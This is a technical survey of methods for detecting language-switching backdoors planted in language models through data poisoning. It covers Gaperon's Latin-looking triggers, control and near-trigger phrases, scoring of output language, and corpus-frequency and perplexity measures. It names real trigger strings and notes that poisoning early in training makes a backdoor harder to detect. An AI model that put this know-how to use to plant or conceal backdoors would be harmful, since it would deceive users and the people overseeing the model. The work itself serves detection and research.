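Foreign text in a prompt can make a model switch languages. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, added distracting Hindi text to prompts that asked factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B then wrote 58% of its responses in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The other models in the study more often declined to answer instead, so a tester can't assume that a foreign phrase will affect every model the same way.

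Marwah and colleagues reviewed 148 switched answers to questions the model had answered correctly without the Hindi text, and 120 were still correct, although they were in the wrong script. A fluent, relevant answer in another language is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

Invented Latin reduces this problem because the triggers contain no ordinary French or German words. It doesn't remove the problem completely, since French developed from Latin.

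### Latin's closeness to French

A Latin phrase might make a model more likely to switch to French because the two languages share many roots and word endings. "Magnificat" in the French trigger resembles the French word *magnifique*. It is also a real Latin word and the name of a famous Christian hymn, so even an invented trigger can contain a familiar word.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* provides some evidence that the Latin fragments in Gaperon-8B's French trigger account for little of its effect. With the trigger's nine tokens shuffled, the model favoured French over English for the next token on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% with the trigger intact. The shuffled tokens look partly French in the model's earliest layers, but this resemblance soon fades.

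Shuffling also breaks up the words, so this result is weak evidence about how a model responds to a real Latin sentence such as *Gloria in excelsis Deo*, which it may have seen many times in French texts about music or religion.

The German trigger is better evidence against this explanation. Both Gaperon triggers look like Latin, but one leads to French and the other to German. If Latin-looking text generally led to French, the German trigger should too, but the 8B model switches to German 98.3% of the time. A tester who finds a Latin phrase that leads to German can therefore largely rule out Latin's closeness to French as the cause. This argument doesn't work for a phrase that leads to French.

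### A default language

A phrase that disrupts a model may make it fall back on a language that was common in its training data. For Gaperon, that language would probably be French, which made up 24–39% of the training data. English made up 54–65%, and code most of the rest. Antoun and colleagues put German at less than 1%.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) disabled parts of the models that help determine the output language. The models became worse at predicting German text, but the 8B and 24B models predicted French about as well as before. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is "a default mode" for these models because they were trained on so much of it, but they did not test that explanation separately.

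Another model family shows a similar effect more directly. *Unlearning* is further training that aims to make a model forget particular information. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) reports that after unlearning with English data only, Qwen2 gave most of its answers in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. Llama 2, which was trained mainly on English, did not switch languages, but a test that starts in English would not reveal whether it also fell back on its main language.

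The training mix also roughly limits how often a fallback should produce each language. If an out-of-place phrase acts like a document boundary, as the previous section suggested it might, Gaperon should follow it with French roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the time and with German less than 1%. These figures are approximate because the shares count tokens, not documents. Even so, a fallback could plausibly explain a 30% switch to French, but not a 98.9% switch to French or a 98.3% switch to German.

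Gaperon could also switch to French without a backdoor because its training data included pairs of English and French translations, some of them from thesis abstracts and song lyrics. If a phrase regularly appeared between the English and French versions, the model could learn to follow it with French, as with the motto in the bilingual magazine described earlier.

### Spontaneous language confusion

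Models sometimes answer in the wrong language even when the prompt contains no unusual phrase, a problem researchers call *language confusion*. In 2024, Marchisio and colleagues introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark to measure it. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) describes the benchmark as covering 15 languages in two settings. In the monolingual setting, the prompt and the expected answer are in the same language. In the cross-lingual setting, the user asks in English for an answer in another language. One of the benchmark's main measures, the line-level pass rate, checks the language of each line of the response.

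Small models can do badly on this benchmark. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B, a base model with half a billion parameters, had pass rates in the monolingual setting of 59% for French, 64% for German and only 45% for English. A tester using a model like this would see many apparent activations without a trigger.

Larger models make fewer mistakes. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) tested several leading models of the time on translation into languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, and counted the responses that contained characters from the wrong script:

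| Model | Stray Chinese or Japanese characters | Stray Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.27% | 5.07% |

These rates aren't directly comparable with results from a language-switching test. They count a single stray character as an error, whereas the test counts only a complete change of language. Counting characters from the wrong script would also miss a switch from English to French, because both languages use the Latin alphabet.

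Clarke and colleagues used control prompts that are closer to what a tester needs. Their fine-tuned Qwen3-8B models gave no German answers to English questions that contained other names or no name. The model therefore seems to switch to German spontaneously only rarely, at least for short conversational questions.

Rare switches can still mislead a tester when the apparent effect is small. Suppose a model spontaneously switches to French on 2% of English passages. A test with 200 passages would produce four switches on average, but about one test in twenty would produce eight or more. A tester who tried 50 harmless phrases would probably find two or three that seemed to double the normal rate. Language confusion is therefore a good explanation for eight French continuations out of 200, though not for a 99% success rate.

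### Identifying the language of the output

The most direct way to score a switch is to let the model write a continuation and run a language-identification program on it. Antoun and colleagues generate up to 64 tokens and run fastText on only the new text, so the English prompt and the Latin trigger don't affect the result. Clarke and colleagues use a different classifier on the first 512 characters of each response. They count the response as German if German is the most likely language and scores at least 0.5. When a model answers in German often enough, they also have another language model check that a sample of its answers makes sense.

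Short continuations are hard to classify because they may contain too little evidence. "Distance: 5 km" is valid in both English and French. A program that must choose one language will still label it, so a tester should set a minimum length or allow the result "unclear".

Mixed-language text causes a different problem, because a single label doesn't show when the switch happened. In one example from Antoun and colleagues, a continuation finishes an English sentence with the word "surmount" and then continues in French. FastText labels the whole continuation French, which is reasonable for testing whether the model switched. But if a model wrote three English sentences and then quoted a long French one, the text might get the same label.

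Scoring smaller pieces of text can reveal such mixtures. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) classifies individual tokens by their characters and uses fastText to classify each line and the whole response. Classifying by characters works well for English and Hindi, which use different scripts, but badly for English and French. *TLPO* (2026), for example, counts a word as correct if all its characters belong to the target language's character set. With English as the target, the French word *maison* would count as correct, though *célèbre* would not because of its accents.

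Latin output needs its own label. If a model responds to a Latin phrase by reciting more Latin, a classifier without a Latin category will label the output as another language, likely French or Italian. The tester would then record a switch to French when the model had only continued a familiar quotation. Even a classifier with a Latin category may be unreliable on just a few words. Reading a sample of the continuations is a simple way to catch these errors.

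### Comparing French and English next tokens

A tester can also score a switch without generating any text. Before choosing the next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a *logit*. A higher logit means a higher probability. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* compares the average logit of a set of French tokens, $F$, with that of a set of English tokens, $E$:

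$$LD = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t \in F} \text{logit}(t) - \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t \in E} \text{logit}(t)$$

A positive difference means that the French tokens have the higher average. In Gaperon-8B, the median was −0.7 without the trigger, −0.5 with the trigger's tokens shuffled, and +5.5 with the intact trigger. This measure is useful for studying how a trigger works because it can detect shifts towards French that are too small to change the language of the generated text.

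But a positive difference does not always mean that the model will write French. Suppose the English words are "the", with a logit of 10, and "and", with a logit of −2, while the French words "le" and "la" both have logits of 5. The French average is 5 and the English average is 4, so the difference is +1. But "the" is about 148 times as likely as "le", because probabilities grow exponentially with logits. The low logit for "and" lowers the English average without making English unlikely.

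The choice of tokens can also distort the result. *On*, *pour* and *comment* are words in both English and French, so a high score for one of them is weak evidence of which language the model is using. Latin and French also share words, such as *et* and *est*. In the Latin hymn, *et* follows *Magnificat anima mea Dominum*. A model that has memorised the hymn would give *et* a high logit, and if *et* is in the French set, this would look like a shift towards French.

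Antoun and colleagues use a version of the score that sums the logits instead of averaging them. Their French set has up to 20 tokens, and their English set comes from six common words. Adding 1 to every logit would leave the model's probabilities unchanged, but with 20 French tokens and six English ones it would raise the score by 14. A sum over sets of different sizes would therefore be unreliable for deciding whether the model has switched languages, but they use fastText for that and use the score only to study which internal features contribute to the output.

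Both versions measure only the prediction for the next token. A model could begin with a French book title and return to English, or finish an English sentence before switching to French. A tester who uses the logit difference to screen many phrases should therefore generate full continuations for the promising ones before reporting a switch.

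## Which control phrases rule out familiarity?

A control phrase takes the trigger's place in a prompt and shares some property with it, such as its length or its resemblance to Latin. If the model keeps writing English after the control, that property is not enough to cause the switch away from English. Each control tests only one or two explanations, so a tester needs several controls.

The table applies nine controls to Gaperon-8B's French trigger, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". The made-up examples are only illustrations, and a tester would have to check how many tokens they contain. The last column shows whether researchers have published a test of each control on a language-switching backdoor.

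| Control | Example | Explanation it removes if the model stays in English | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | The English passage alone | The model switches spontaneously | Yes |
| Neutral filler of equal length | Nine common English words | Any added text causes the switch | Yes |
| Near-trigger | "Nocturnus Aurorum Benedictus" | Any similar phrase causes the switch | Yes |
| Invented phrase matched in tokens | "Vesperium Calidorum Fortunat" | Any strange Latin-looking phrase causes the switch | Yes, but without a published switching rate |
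| Trigger's tokens scrambled | "Magnurn usAurific Noctorumat" | The trigger's pieces cause the switch in any order | Yes |
| Trigger's words reordered | "Aurorum Nocturnus Magnificat" | The words cause the switch in any order | Yes, and it usually still works |
| Famous Latin phrase | "Gloria in excelsis Deo" | Any well-known Latin phrase causes the switch | No |
| Equally frequent English phrase | A phrase with the same count in the training data | Any phrase the model has seen that often causes the switch | No |
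| Famous French phrase | "Liberté, égalité, fraternité" | None, because it should cause some switching | No |

The famous French phrase is a positive control that checks whether the test can detect an ordinary switch from English to French. If even French phrases never lead the model to continue in French, the passages may make English so likely that the other controls provide little evidence.

### Baselines with and without filler

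Leaving the phrase out shows how often the model switches without it. But adding any text changes the prompt, so a tester also needs a baseline with harmless text of the same length.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* includes both a filler baseline and a no-phrase baseline. The researchers made the filler by replacing the trigger's nine tokens with words drawn at random from 50 common English ones, such as "the" and "of". The median logit difference between French and English tokens was −2.4 with the filler and −0.7 with no phrase, so the filler made the model favour English more strongly.

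The choice of baseline therefore affects how large the effects of other controls appear. The scrambled trigger's median of −0.5 is 1.9 above the filler's but only 0.2 above the median with no phrase, so a tester who used only the filler as a baseline could report a sizeable shift towards French when the shift from the passage with no phrase is slight. The comparison with the filler is approximate because that test used 30 prompts and the others used 100.

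### Near-triggers

To test whether the model responds only to the exact trigger, Souly and colleagues measure near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but wrong phrase on which the model does not switch language. In their Pythia experiments, mixing poisoned samples with clean ones did not reduce near-trigger accuracy. Training on several batches made up entirely of poisoned samples reduced it somewhat, without changing clean accuracy. When they went back to training on clean text, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while the attack success rate fell only slowly. Clean text probably restores near-trigger accuracy because it contains many unusual phrases that are not followed by German.

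Souly and colleagues note that this gives an attacker a reason to poison early, since later training makes the backdoor harder to detect. It also means that near-trigger accuracy depends partly on when the poisoning happened. A model poisoned at the very end of training may respond to wrong phrases that it would have ignored after a little more clean text.

They also tested near-triggers on one of their backdoored Llama models. It refused every harmful request that came without a phrase and 93% of those with a near-trigger, but it complied with 96% after the real trigger. The backdoor therefore seems fairly specific to the exact trigger. However, the paper doesn't give the wording of the near-triggers, and the 93% figure depends heavily on it, because a phrase that differs from the trigger by one letter is a much stricter test than one that merely looks Latin.

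In Khilar's example of a strict near-trigger, the trigger was "Zenith protocol:" and the decoy was "Nadir protocol:", which keeps the second word and the punctuation but replaces the first word with its opposite.

### When wrong phrases also work

A near-trigger that changes the output is harder to interpret than one that doesn't, because a planted backdoor can respond to a wide range of phrases. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, fine-tuned three chat models to refuse ordinary requests that contained the string "tq". They then tried six other two-letter strings, including "zx" and "qv", and calculated what they call selectivity:

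$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

$A$ is the refusal rate with the real trigger, and $C_j$ is the refusal rate with control string $j$. Selectivity is near 1 when only the real trigger causes refusals, and near 0 when the control strings cause them just as often.

When the trigger was always at the end of the request, Qwen2.5-3B refused 99.5% of requests with "tq", 99.0% with a wrong string and 0.3% with no string. The model had a planted backdoor, but it had learned to refuse after almost any odd string at the end of a request. A tester who compared "tq" only with no string would think the trigger was almost perfect, while one who used the six controls would find a selectivity of 0.005 and might conclude that there was no trigger.

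The same recipe produced very different results in other models. Gemma-3-4B refused only 13% of requests with a wrong string. Three copies of Llama-3.2-3B refused 39%, 82% and 91%, though they differed only in random choices such as which examples to poison and in what order to train on them. A low near-trigger accuracy therefore shows only that the exact wording isn't necessary, and the model may still have a backdoor.

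The choice of controls can also reverse a tester's conclusion. In another experiment, Sumit and colleagues used the trigger "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." Some of their control sentences mentioned outside circumstances, such as the weather or the available meeting rooms, and others asked for a particular sort of answer, such as a concise one. Their figures imply that Qwen refused about 83% of requests with a sentence about circumstances but only 7% of those with a sentence about the answer. A tester who used only one kind of control would have judged the backdoor very broad or very exact, depending on which kind it was.

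Individual phrases can differ just as much. One Llama model refused only 4% of requests that ended in "qv", although it averaged at least 39% across the six strings. A tester should therefore use several phrases of each kind and report the results for each one separately.

### Invented Latin

Gaperon's triggers are strange, Latin-looking phrases made of rare words that the tokenizer breaks into pieces. Any of these properties might affect a model without a backdoor. An invented phrase with the same properties can test their combined effect.

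Lasnier and colleagues built the most careful set of control phrases. For each of the two target languages, they wrote ten fake Latin triggers that matched the real one's token count word by word. Using ten phrases averages out the peculiarities of any one, such as a word that happens to resemble French.

The paper uses fake triggers to find out which parts of the model respond to the real one. When internal states from prompts with the real trigger were swapped into prompts with a fake, a French or German continuation became more probable. The real trigger therefore carries information about the output language that the fakes lack. But the paper doesn't report the wording of the fakes or how often they changed the language of generated text, so it doesn't provide a near-trigger accuracy. An ordinary language-switching test on the fakes would be easy to run and would provide that figure.

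It isn't clear how much the number of tokens matters. Sumit and colleagues used two-letter control strings, some one token long and others two, and found no consistent difference in refusals between them. Two-token strings caused more refusals in the Qwen models trained with the trigger at random positions (60% compared with 43%), but fewer in the Llama models trained with the trigger at the end (62% compared with 79%). Matching the token count is still sensible for a nine-token trigger, since a mismatch could be much larger than one token.

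A control also has to go in the same place as the trigger. Qwen and Llama models trained with "tq" at the end of a request refused nearly 100% of the time, but when Sumit and colleagues moved it to the middle, the refusal rate fell to between 8% and 14%. A tester who put the trigger at the end and the controls in the middle could mistake an effect of position for an effect of wording.

### Scrambled tokens and reordered words

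Scrambling a trigger keeps its tokens and changes only their order. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* uses a three-word trigger, and the tokenizer splits each word into three tokens. The paper tests both shuffling all nine tokens, which breaks up the words, and reordering the words while leaving each one whole.

Shuffling the tokens cut the share of prompts on which the model favoured French for the next token from 98% to 12%. The paper gives no corresponding percentage for prompts without a phrase, so the model might have favoured French on some or all of that 12% even without the shuffled tokens. The small difference between the medians suggests that shuffled tokens have little effect on most prompts.

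A random shuffle can also leave part of the trigger in place. By a simple count, about 4% of the possible orderings keep at least one of the three words whole. A tester can discard those orderings.

Reordering whole words gave a very different result:

| Order of the words | Switched to French |
|---|---|
| Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat (the trigger) | 98.9% |
| Aurorum Nocturnus Magnificat | 96.6% |
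| Magnificat Nocturnus Aurorum | 96.4% |
| Aurorum Magnificat Nocturnus | 96.4% |
| Nocturnus Magnificat Aurorum | 96.2% |
| Magnificat Aurorum Nocturnus | 69.8% |

Four of the five wrong orders worked almost as well as the right one, and even the full reversal worked on most prompts. The researchers suggest that the model first assembles each word from its tokens and then combines the three words in a way that depends little on their order. Training didn't require the model to distinguish between orders, since the poisoned samples always contained the words in the right order and ordinary text wouldn't contain them in a wrong one.

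A reordered trigger is therefore a poor negative control. A tester who used "Aurorum Nocturnus Magnificat" as the wrong phrase would get a near-trigger accuracy of 3.4%. The tester could then conclude that any odd Latin phrase makes the model produce French, when it is responding to the planted words.

Reordering is more useful as a test for recitation. If a phrase changes the output because it opens a memorised passage, changing the word order should usually stop the model from reciting it. For example, no well-known paragraph about Descartes begins with *Sum ergo cogito*. If a phrase works in nearly every order, its effect probably does not come from a single passage, although each word could still be associated with French on its own.

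Testing parts of the trigger would help check that possibility. Sumit and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Yang and others with introducing the *false triggered rate*, which measures how often fragments of a longer trigger set off a backdoor. For Gaperon, the most informative fragment would be "Magnificat", because it is also the name of a hymn.

### Why these controls leave familiarity open

Gaperon-8B is probably familiar with its trigger, because Godey and colleagues put it in 25,600 training samples. The shuffled tokens and the invented Latin presumably never appeared in its training data. Replacing the trigger with either control therefore removes both the planted link to French and the model's familiarity with the phrase, so the result can't show which one mattered.

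A model with no backdoor might tend to continue in French after "Gloria in excelsis Deo" because the phrase appeared often in French texts about music in its training data. Shuffling the tokens would remove the effect, because the phrase would no longer be familiar. Invented Latin of the same length and neutral filler would also have no effect. A tester would expect the same results from a planted trigger, so these controls do not rule out familiarity.

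The existing controls don't measure how much switching a familiar phrase can cause by itself. This matters little for Gaperon, because its developers planted the triggers and published them. But a tester who finds an unknown phrase in someone else's model needs that measurement.

None of the published studies of language-switching backdoors seems to have tried a famous phrase or one matched to the trigger by frequency. *BadNL* (2020) reports the closest experiment, which varied how common the trigger word was in datasets of film and product reviews. The attack success rate was close to 100% in most settings and slightly higher for rarer words. These results show how a trigger's frequency affects an attack, but not how the model would respond to an equally frequent word without a planted link.

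When Antoun and colleagues studied Gaperon's internals, they included a positive control, comparing triggered prompts with ordinary requests to translate English text into French or German. Without that comparison, they could have mistaken an internal signal to write in French for a response to the trigger. Their other control was a random sample of training text with the triggers removed. It would have included some famous phrases by chance, but they didn't test those phrases separately.

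### The missing experiment

A test of familiarity could use Gaperon-8B, because its trigger and much of its training mix are public. It would need four groups of 30 phrases:

- **Famous Latin phrases**, such as *carpe diem*, *habeas corpus* and "Gloria in excelsis Deo". The tester should leave out "Magnificat anima mea Dominum", which shares a word with the trigger, and test it separately.
- **Frequent English phrases**, each with about 25,600 occurrences in the training data, to match the trigger.
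- **Invented Latin phrases** built like the fakes of Lasnier and colleagues.
- **Famous French phrases**, including some that rarely appear in English. *C'est la vie* is a weak choice by itself, because English writers often use it and carry on in English. The opening sentence of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time* should have a stronger effect.

The tester would also run the French trigger, the German trigger, neutral filler and no phrase at all.

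The prompts could follow Lasnier and colleagues, who used the first 20 to 100 words of English web passages from after the model's training cutoff. Cutting by word count makes most prompts stop mid-sentence, which matches the poisoned samples they reproduce, where the trigger also interrupts a sentence. One sample breaks off after "analyze large volumes", gives the trigger and continues with "de données". If the controls came after a full stop instead, the model would have a natural place to start something new, and the comparison would be unfair. Every phrase should come after the same passages.

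The tester would learn more from adding phrases than from adding passages. If a phrase never causes a switch in 200 passages, its true switch rate is below about 2% by the same 95% interval that Antoun and colleagues use, which is precise enough. But if a tester tries only ten famous phrases and none causes a switch, as many as 26% of all famous phrases might still do so. With 30 phrases, that limit falls to about 10%. Testing 30 phrases from each of the four groups on 200 passages would require 24,000 short continuations, a modest amount of work for a model of this size.

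The margins of error should account for the use of the same passages with different phrases. Some passages will be easier to switch than others whatever the phrase, so responses to the same passage should not be treated as independent. Sumit and colleagues tested eight versions of each of 120 requests and sampled eight responses to each version, for 7,680 responses per model. They repeatedly resampled the 120 requests, keeping all versions of a request together. In the proposed experiment, the tester should resample both the passages and the phrases.

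The next table gives the expected rate of switching to French for each explanation, compared with the rate when there is no phrase.

| Cause of switching | Invented Latin | Famous Latin | Frequent English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a planted link | Same | Same | Same |
| Latin's closeness to French | Higher | Higher | Same |
| The phrase's usual French surroundings | Same | Higher for some phrases | Same |
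| Familiarity itself | Same | Higher | Higher |
| Disruption by an out-of-place phrase | Higher | Higher | Higher |

Under every explanation, the famous French phrases should cause some switching, and the French trigger should still work about 99% of the time. More than one cause could operate at once, so the results might not match a single row. The size of the effect would help separate the causes. For example, if disruption makes the model fall back on its training mix, it should respond in French to at most a quarter to two-fifths of prompts.

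Most phrases will probably have no effect, while a few Latin ones that are common in French texts may slightly increase how often the model switches out of English. A model given an English passage tends strongly to continue in English, and famous Latin phrases also appear in plenty of English writing. But an average across phrases would hide a single false trigger, which a tester needs to know about. If 29 of the 30 Latin phrases never caused a switch and the other caused one on 90% of prompts, the average would be only 3%.

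Even this experiment would not fully separate familiarity from a planted link, because famous phrases differ from the trigger in meaning, age and typical context. A cleaner test would plant two invented phrases equally often and in similar places. French would always follow the first, and the original English would continue after the second. If the second phrase never caused a switch to French, repeated exposure alone could not explain why the first one did.

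A tester could do this without training a large model from scratch, by resuming the training of an existing model, as Souly and colleagues did, and planting both phrases in the same run. Swapping the phrases' roles in another run would rule out the explanation that one of them sounds more French.

### Checking that the phrase reached the model

All of these comparisons assume that the model received the phrase. In a chat or agent system, software often edits the text first. It may cut the beginning or end of a long conversation to fit the model's context window (the amount of text the model can process at once), keep only recent messages, or replace older ones with a summary. These edits can remove the phrase or change its wording. For example, a summary might turn *carpe diem* into "seize the day".

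Suppose a tester adds the trigger to 1,000 long conversations and the software cuts it from 200 of them. If the model switches to French in 99% of the other 800, the tester will count 792 switches and report an attack success rate of 79%. If the software cuts the trigger from every conversation, a backdoored model will look clean.

Cutting a control phrase causes the opposite mistake. Without the phrase, the prompt is an ordinary passage, so the model continues in English and the control appears to have no effect. A tester could then conclude that a famous phrase is harmless without having tested it. Cutting only part of a phrase is also a problem, because it leaves just a fragment of the trigger or near-trigger.

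To check that the phrase reached the model intact, the tester should save the final token sequence the model receives and search that instead of the typed text. The tester should also convert the tokens back into text and search the result, because a tokenizer can split the same phrase differently after a space or a line break. The tester should report how many prompts contained the complete phrase and calculate the switching rate from those prompts alone. When comparing several phrases, the tester should keep only the passages in which all of them arrived intact, so that every phrase is tested in the same passages.

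Short prompts make this problem unlikely. Antoun and colleagues tested their triggers on passages of exactly 32 tokens, which is too short for the context window to matter. Testers can start with prompts of that length to check whether a phrase works at all, then try it in long conversations, where either the model or the software around it could cause a failure.

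## How should frequency and familiarity be measured?

A frequent control phrase is useful only if it is about as common in the model's training data as the suspected trigger. When the training data are public, a tester can count both phrases exactly. Two phrases with the same count can differ in the text that follows them and in how familiar they are to the model, so the tester has to measure those too.

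### Exact counts in open corpora

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that counts phrases of any length in trillions of tokens. Older tools stored a table of short phrases with their counts. For five-token phrases in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, that table would take up 28 terabytes and still not contain a nine-token trigger.

Infini-gram uses a *suffix array* instead, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. For the six-word corpus "to be or not to be", the sorted list is:

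1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

Sorting puts every occurrence of "to be" in one block, lines 5 and 6. The engine finds the two ends of the block and calculates the count from the distance between them. It can find each end by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues report an average of less than 20 milliseconds per count, however long or common the phrase is.

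Raw counts depend on corpus size, so a tester should convert them to rates. The last row of this table uses an example from *API Endpoint*, the documentation for the infini-gram engine.

| Phrase | Size of corpus | Occurrences | Per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish trigger in the 13-billion-parameter model of Souly and colleagues | 260 billion tokens | 250 | 1 |
| French trigger in Gaperon-24B | 2 trillion tokens | 25,600 | 13 |
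| "University of Washington" in RedPajama, an open corpus | 1.4 trillion tokens | 2,349,754 | 1,700 |

To match the trigger's rate in Gaperon-24B, a control phrase would have to occur about 17,700 times in RedPajama, so "University of Washington" is far too common. The top row shows that a trigger can also be rare, so a phrase with a low count could still be a trigger.

The engine can count a given phrase but can't list all phrases with a given count, so a tester needs a list of candidates, such as idioms, book titles and website boilerplate, to count one by one. Infini-gram matches whole tokens, so it can miss a phrase after a quotation mark if the tokenizer splits it differently there. A related engine, described in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, matches characters and is case-sensitive, so "Carpe diem" and "carpe diem" need separate searches.

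### False matches in the Gaperon counts

Godey and colleagues used infini-gram to check whether questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, had leaked into the training data of OLMo, a family of open models. They found 24% of the questions in OLMo-2's data, compared with 1% in OLMo-1's.

Some of these matches are false. For example, one MMLU question reads "Which of the following statements is true?", a stock phrase that appears in many unrelated quizzes. The search also missed leaked questions whose formatting had changed on the web. The 24% is therefore a rough estimate.

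A match also doesn't show that the text affected a model. OLMo-2-7B scored 6.2 percentage points higher on the matched questions than on the others, but so did one of the Gaperon-8B models, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.4 points higher. Godey and colleagues point out that the matched questions may simply be easier. Similarly, finding a suspected trigger thousands of times shows only that a model could have learned something from it.

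For HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the right ending for a passage, they used a stricter search. For the examples based on WikiHow articles, they searched for the last sentence of the prompt together with the correct ending. They found 19% of these examples, which occurred a median of 12 times. A stock phrase is much less likely to produce a false match because the ending has to match too. A tester can borrow this method by searching for the suspected trigger together with French words, rather than for the trigger alone.

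### Documents, exposures and continuations

A phrase can have a high count because a few documents repeat it. Infini-News, a search service for archived news, counts every matching position, so one article can add several occurrences. A tester should also count the documents that contain the phrase and the different contexts in which it appears, because a thousand copies of one web page may teach a model only to recite that page.

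The number of occurrences in a corpus can also differ from the number of times the model saw the phrase. Developers read some sources several times and use only part of others. Gaperon's English web data, for example, came from a collection whose makers had removed near-duplicates, which shrank it by 80%. Godey and colleagues then repeated documents according to how many copies there had originally been. If $c_s$ is the phrase's count in source $s$ and $r_s$ is the average number of times the model reads that source, the number of exposures is

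$$E = \sum_s c_s r_s$$

Suppose a motto occurs 10,000 times in a set of web pages and 3,000 times in an encyclopedia, and training uses half of the web pages once and the whole encyclopedia four times. The corpus count is 13,000, but the motto occurs about 17,000 times during training. For Gaperon's triggers the two counts are the same, because training used each poisoned sample once.

The tester also needs to know which language follows the phrase. Infini-gram can show which tokens come next, but a single token is often too little to identify a language. A better method is to retrieve passages containing the phrase, keep those with English before it, and run a language-identification program on the text after it.

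The passages must be sampled at random, because the suffix array sorts occurrences of the phrase by the text that follows and so puts similar continuations next to each other. The first 300 entries could all come from copies of one English page, even if French follows the phrase elsewhere. If none of 300 randomly chosen English passages switches to French after the phrase, the true rate of switching is probably below 1%. A model that switches to French 95% of the time after that phrase isn't just imitating how the phrase is ordinarily used.

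A tester can also start from the model's French output and look for its source. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that finds stretches of a response that occur word for word in the training data. For OLMo-2-32B it searches 4.6 trillion tokens, and it takes about 4.5 seconds per response. It keeps the stretches with the lowest value of

$$\prod_i p(t_i)$$

where $p(t_i)$ is the overall frequency of token $t_i$ in the training data. Long stretches with rare words have the lowest values, so a stock phrase made of common words tends to drop out. Simply keeping the longest stretches led to less relevant documents.

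If the French output matches a long passage that also contains the suspected trigger, the model is probably reciting it. A new continuation about the English passage's subject should match only short fragments. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the output.

Small changes to a text can also make its source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on 7-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it was much worse than another tool at ranking the true source first. It could similarly miss a recitation with a few altered words.

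### The model's own familiarity

Corpus counts are an imperfect guide to what a model knows. Liu and colleagues built a predictor that finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in a corpus and uses only counts of what came next. They compared it with Llama-2 on human-written text. On tokens to which Llama-2 gave a very low probability, the predictor was still right more than 20% of the time, and as much as 50% of the time when the corpus contained only one possible continuation. Part of the gap may exist because the counts came from the Pile, which is not Llama-2's training data.

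The usual measure of how well a model predicts a text is *perplexity*. For a phrase of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t_i$ after all the text before it. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

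Perplexity can be misleading for short phrases, because the first token is nearly always hard to predict. If a model gives the first token of a phrase a probability of 0.0001 and every later token 0.9, a nine-token trigger has a perplexity of about 3, but a two-token motto has a perplexity of about 105. An unfamiliar phrase whose tokens each have a probability of 0.01 scores 100, so the motto would look slightly less familiar than that phrase. Leaving out the first token solves the problem, because the trigger and the motto then both score 1.1 and the unfamiliar phrase still scores 100.

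A completion test, which doesn't use probabilities, gives the model "Nocturnus" and checks whether it continues with "Aurorum Magnificat". Some phrases need a longer start, since a model given only "in" is unlikely to continue with "vino veritas". For both measures, the tester should put the phrase after the same English passages as in the switching test, because a model may recognise a motto in an essay on Rome but not in a recipe.

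### Perplexity filters

Some defences use perplexity to search a prompt for triggers. A typical filter deletes one word at a time and measures how much more natural the rest becomes to a separate language model:

$$s_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x \setminus w_i)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $x \setminus w_i$ is the prompt without word $w_i$. A high $s_i$ marks the word as suspicious. A meaningless string such as "tq" in an English sentence would probably have a high $s_i$.

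Surnames, misspellings, chemical names and Latin mottoes also stand out, so a filter like this produces many false positives. If it flagged only 1% of ordinary words, independently of one another, it would still flag at least one word in 63% of clean 100-word prompts. It would also miss triggers made of ordinary words, such as "Joe Biden" or a polite sentence about the regulatory climate. Deleting one word at a time may not expose even an invented Latin phrase, because the other odd words remain. At best, the filter gives the tester a shortlist of phrases to test for the payload.

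Comparing two models is more informative. An invented trigger should be improbable under an outside model, but the backdoored model was trained on it many times and may complete it easily. A phrase that fits this pattern is worth investigating, although the developer's product names and private boilerplate could fit it too.

Souly and colleagues use perplexity differently, to measure the payload. Their trigger, which makes the model produce gibberish, raised the perplexity of its output by more than 200, and they treat a rise of 50 as a sign of success. This test would not detect a switch to French, because fluent French can have a low perplexity.

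### When the training data are closed

When a model's training data is secret, public web text is the obvious substitute. Infini-gram mini covers seven monthly Common Crawl snapshots from 2025, the Pile, and the filtered web corpus DCLM. A phrase's frequency can differ considerably between these sources. For example, "University of Washington" occurs about 98 times per gigabyte in the January 2025 snapshot and 192 in DCLM.

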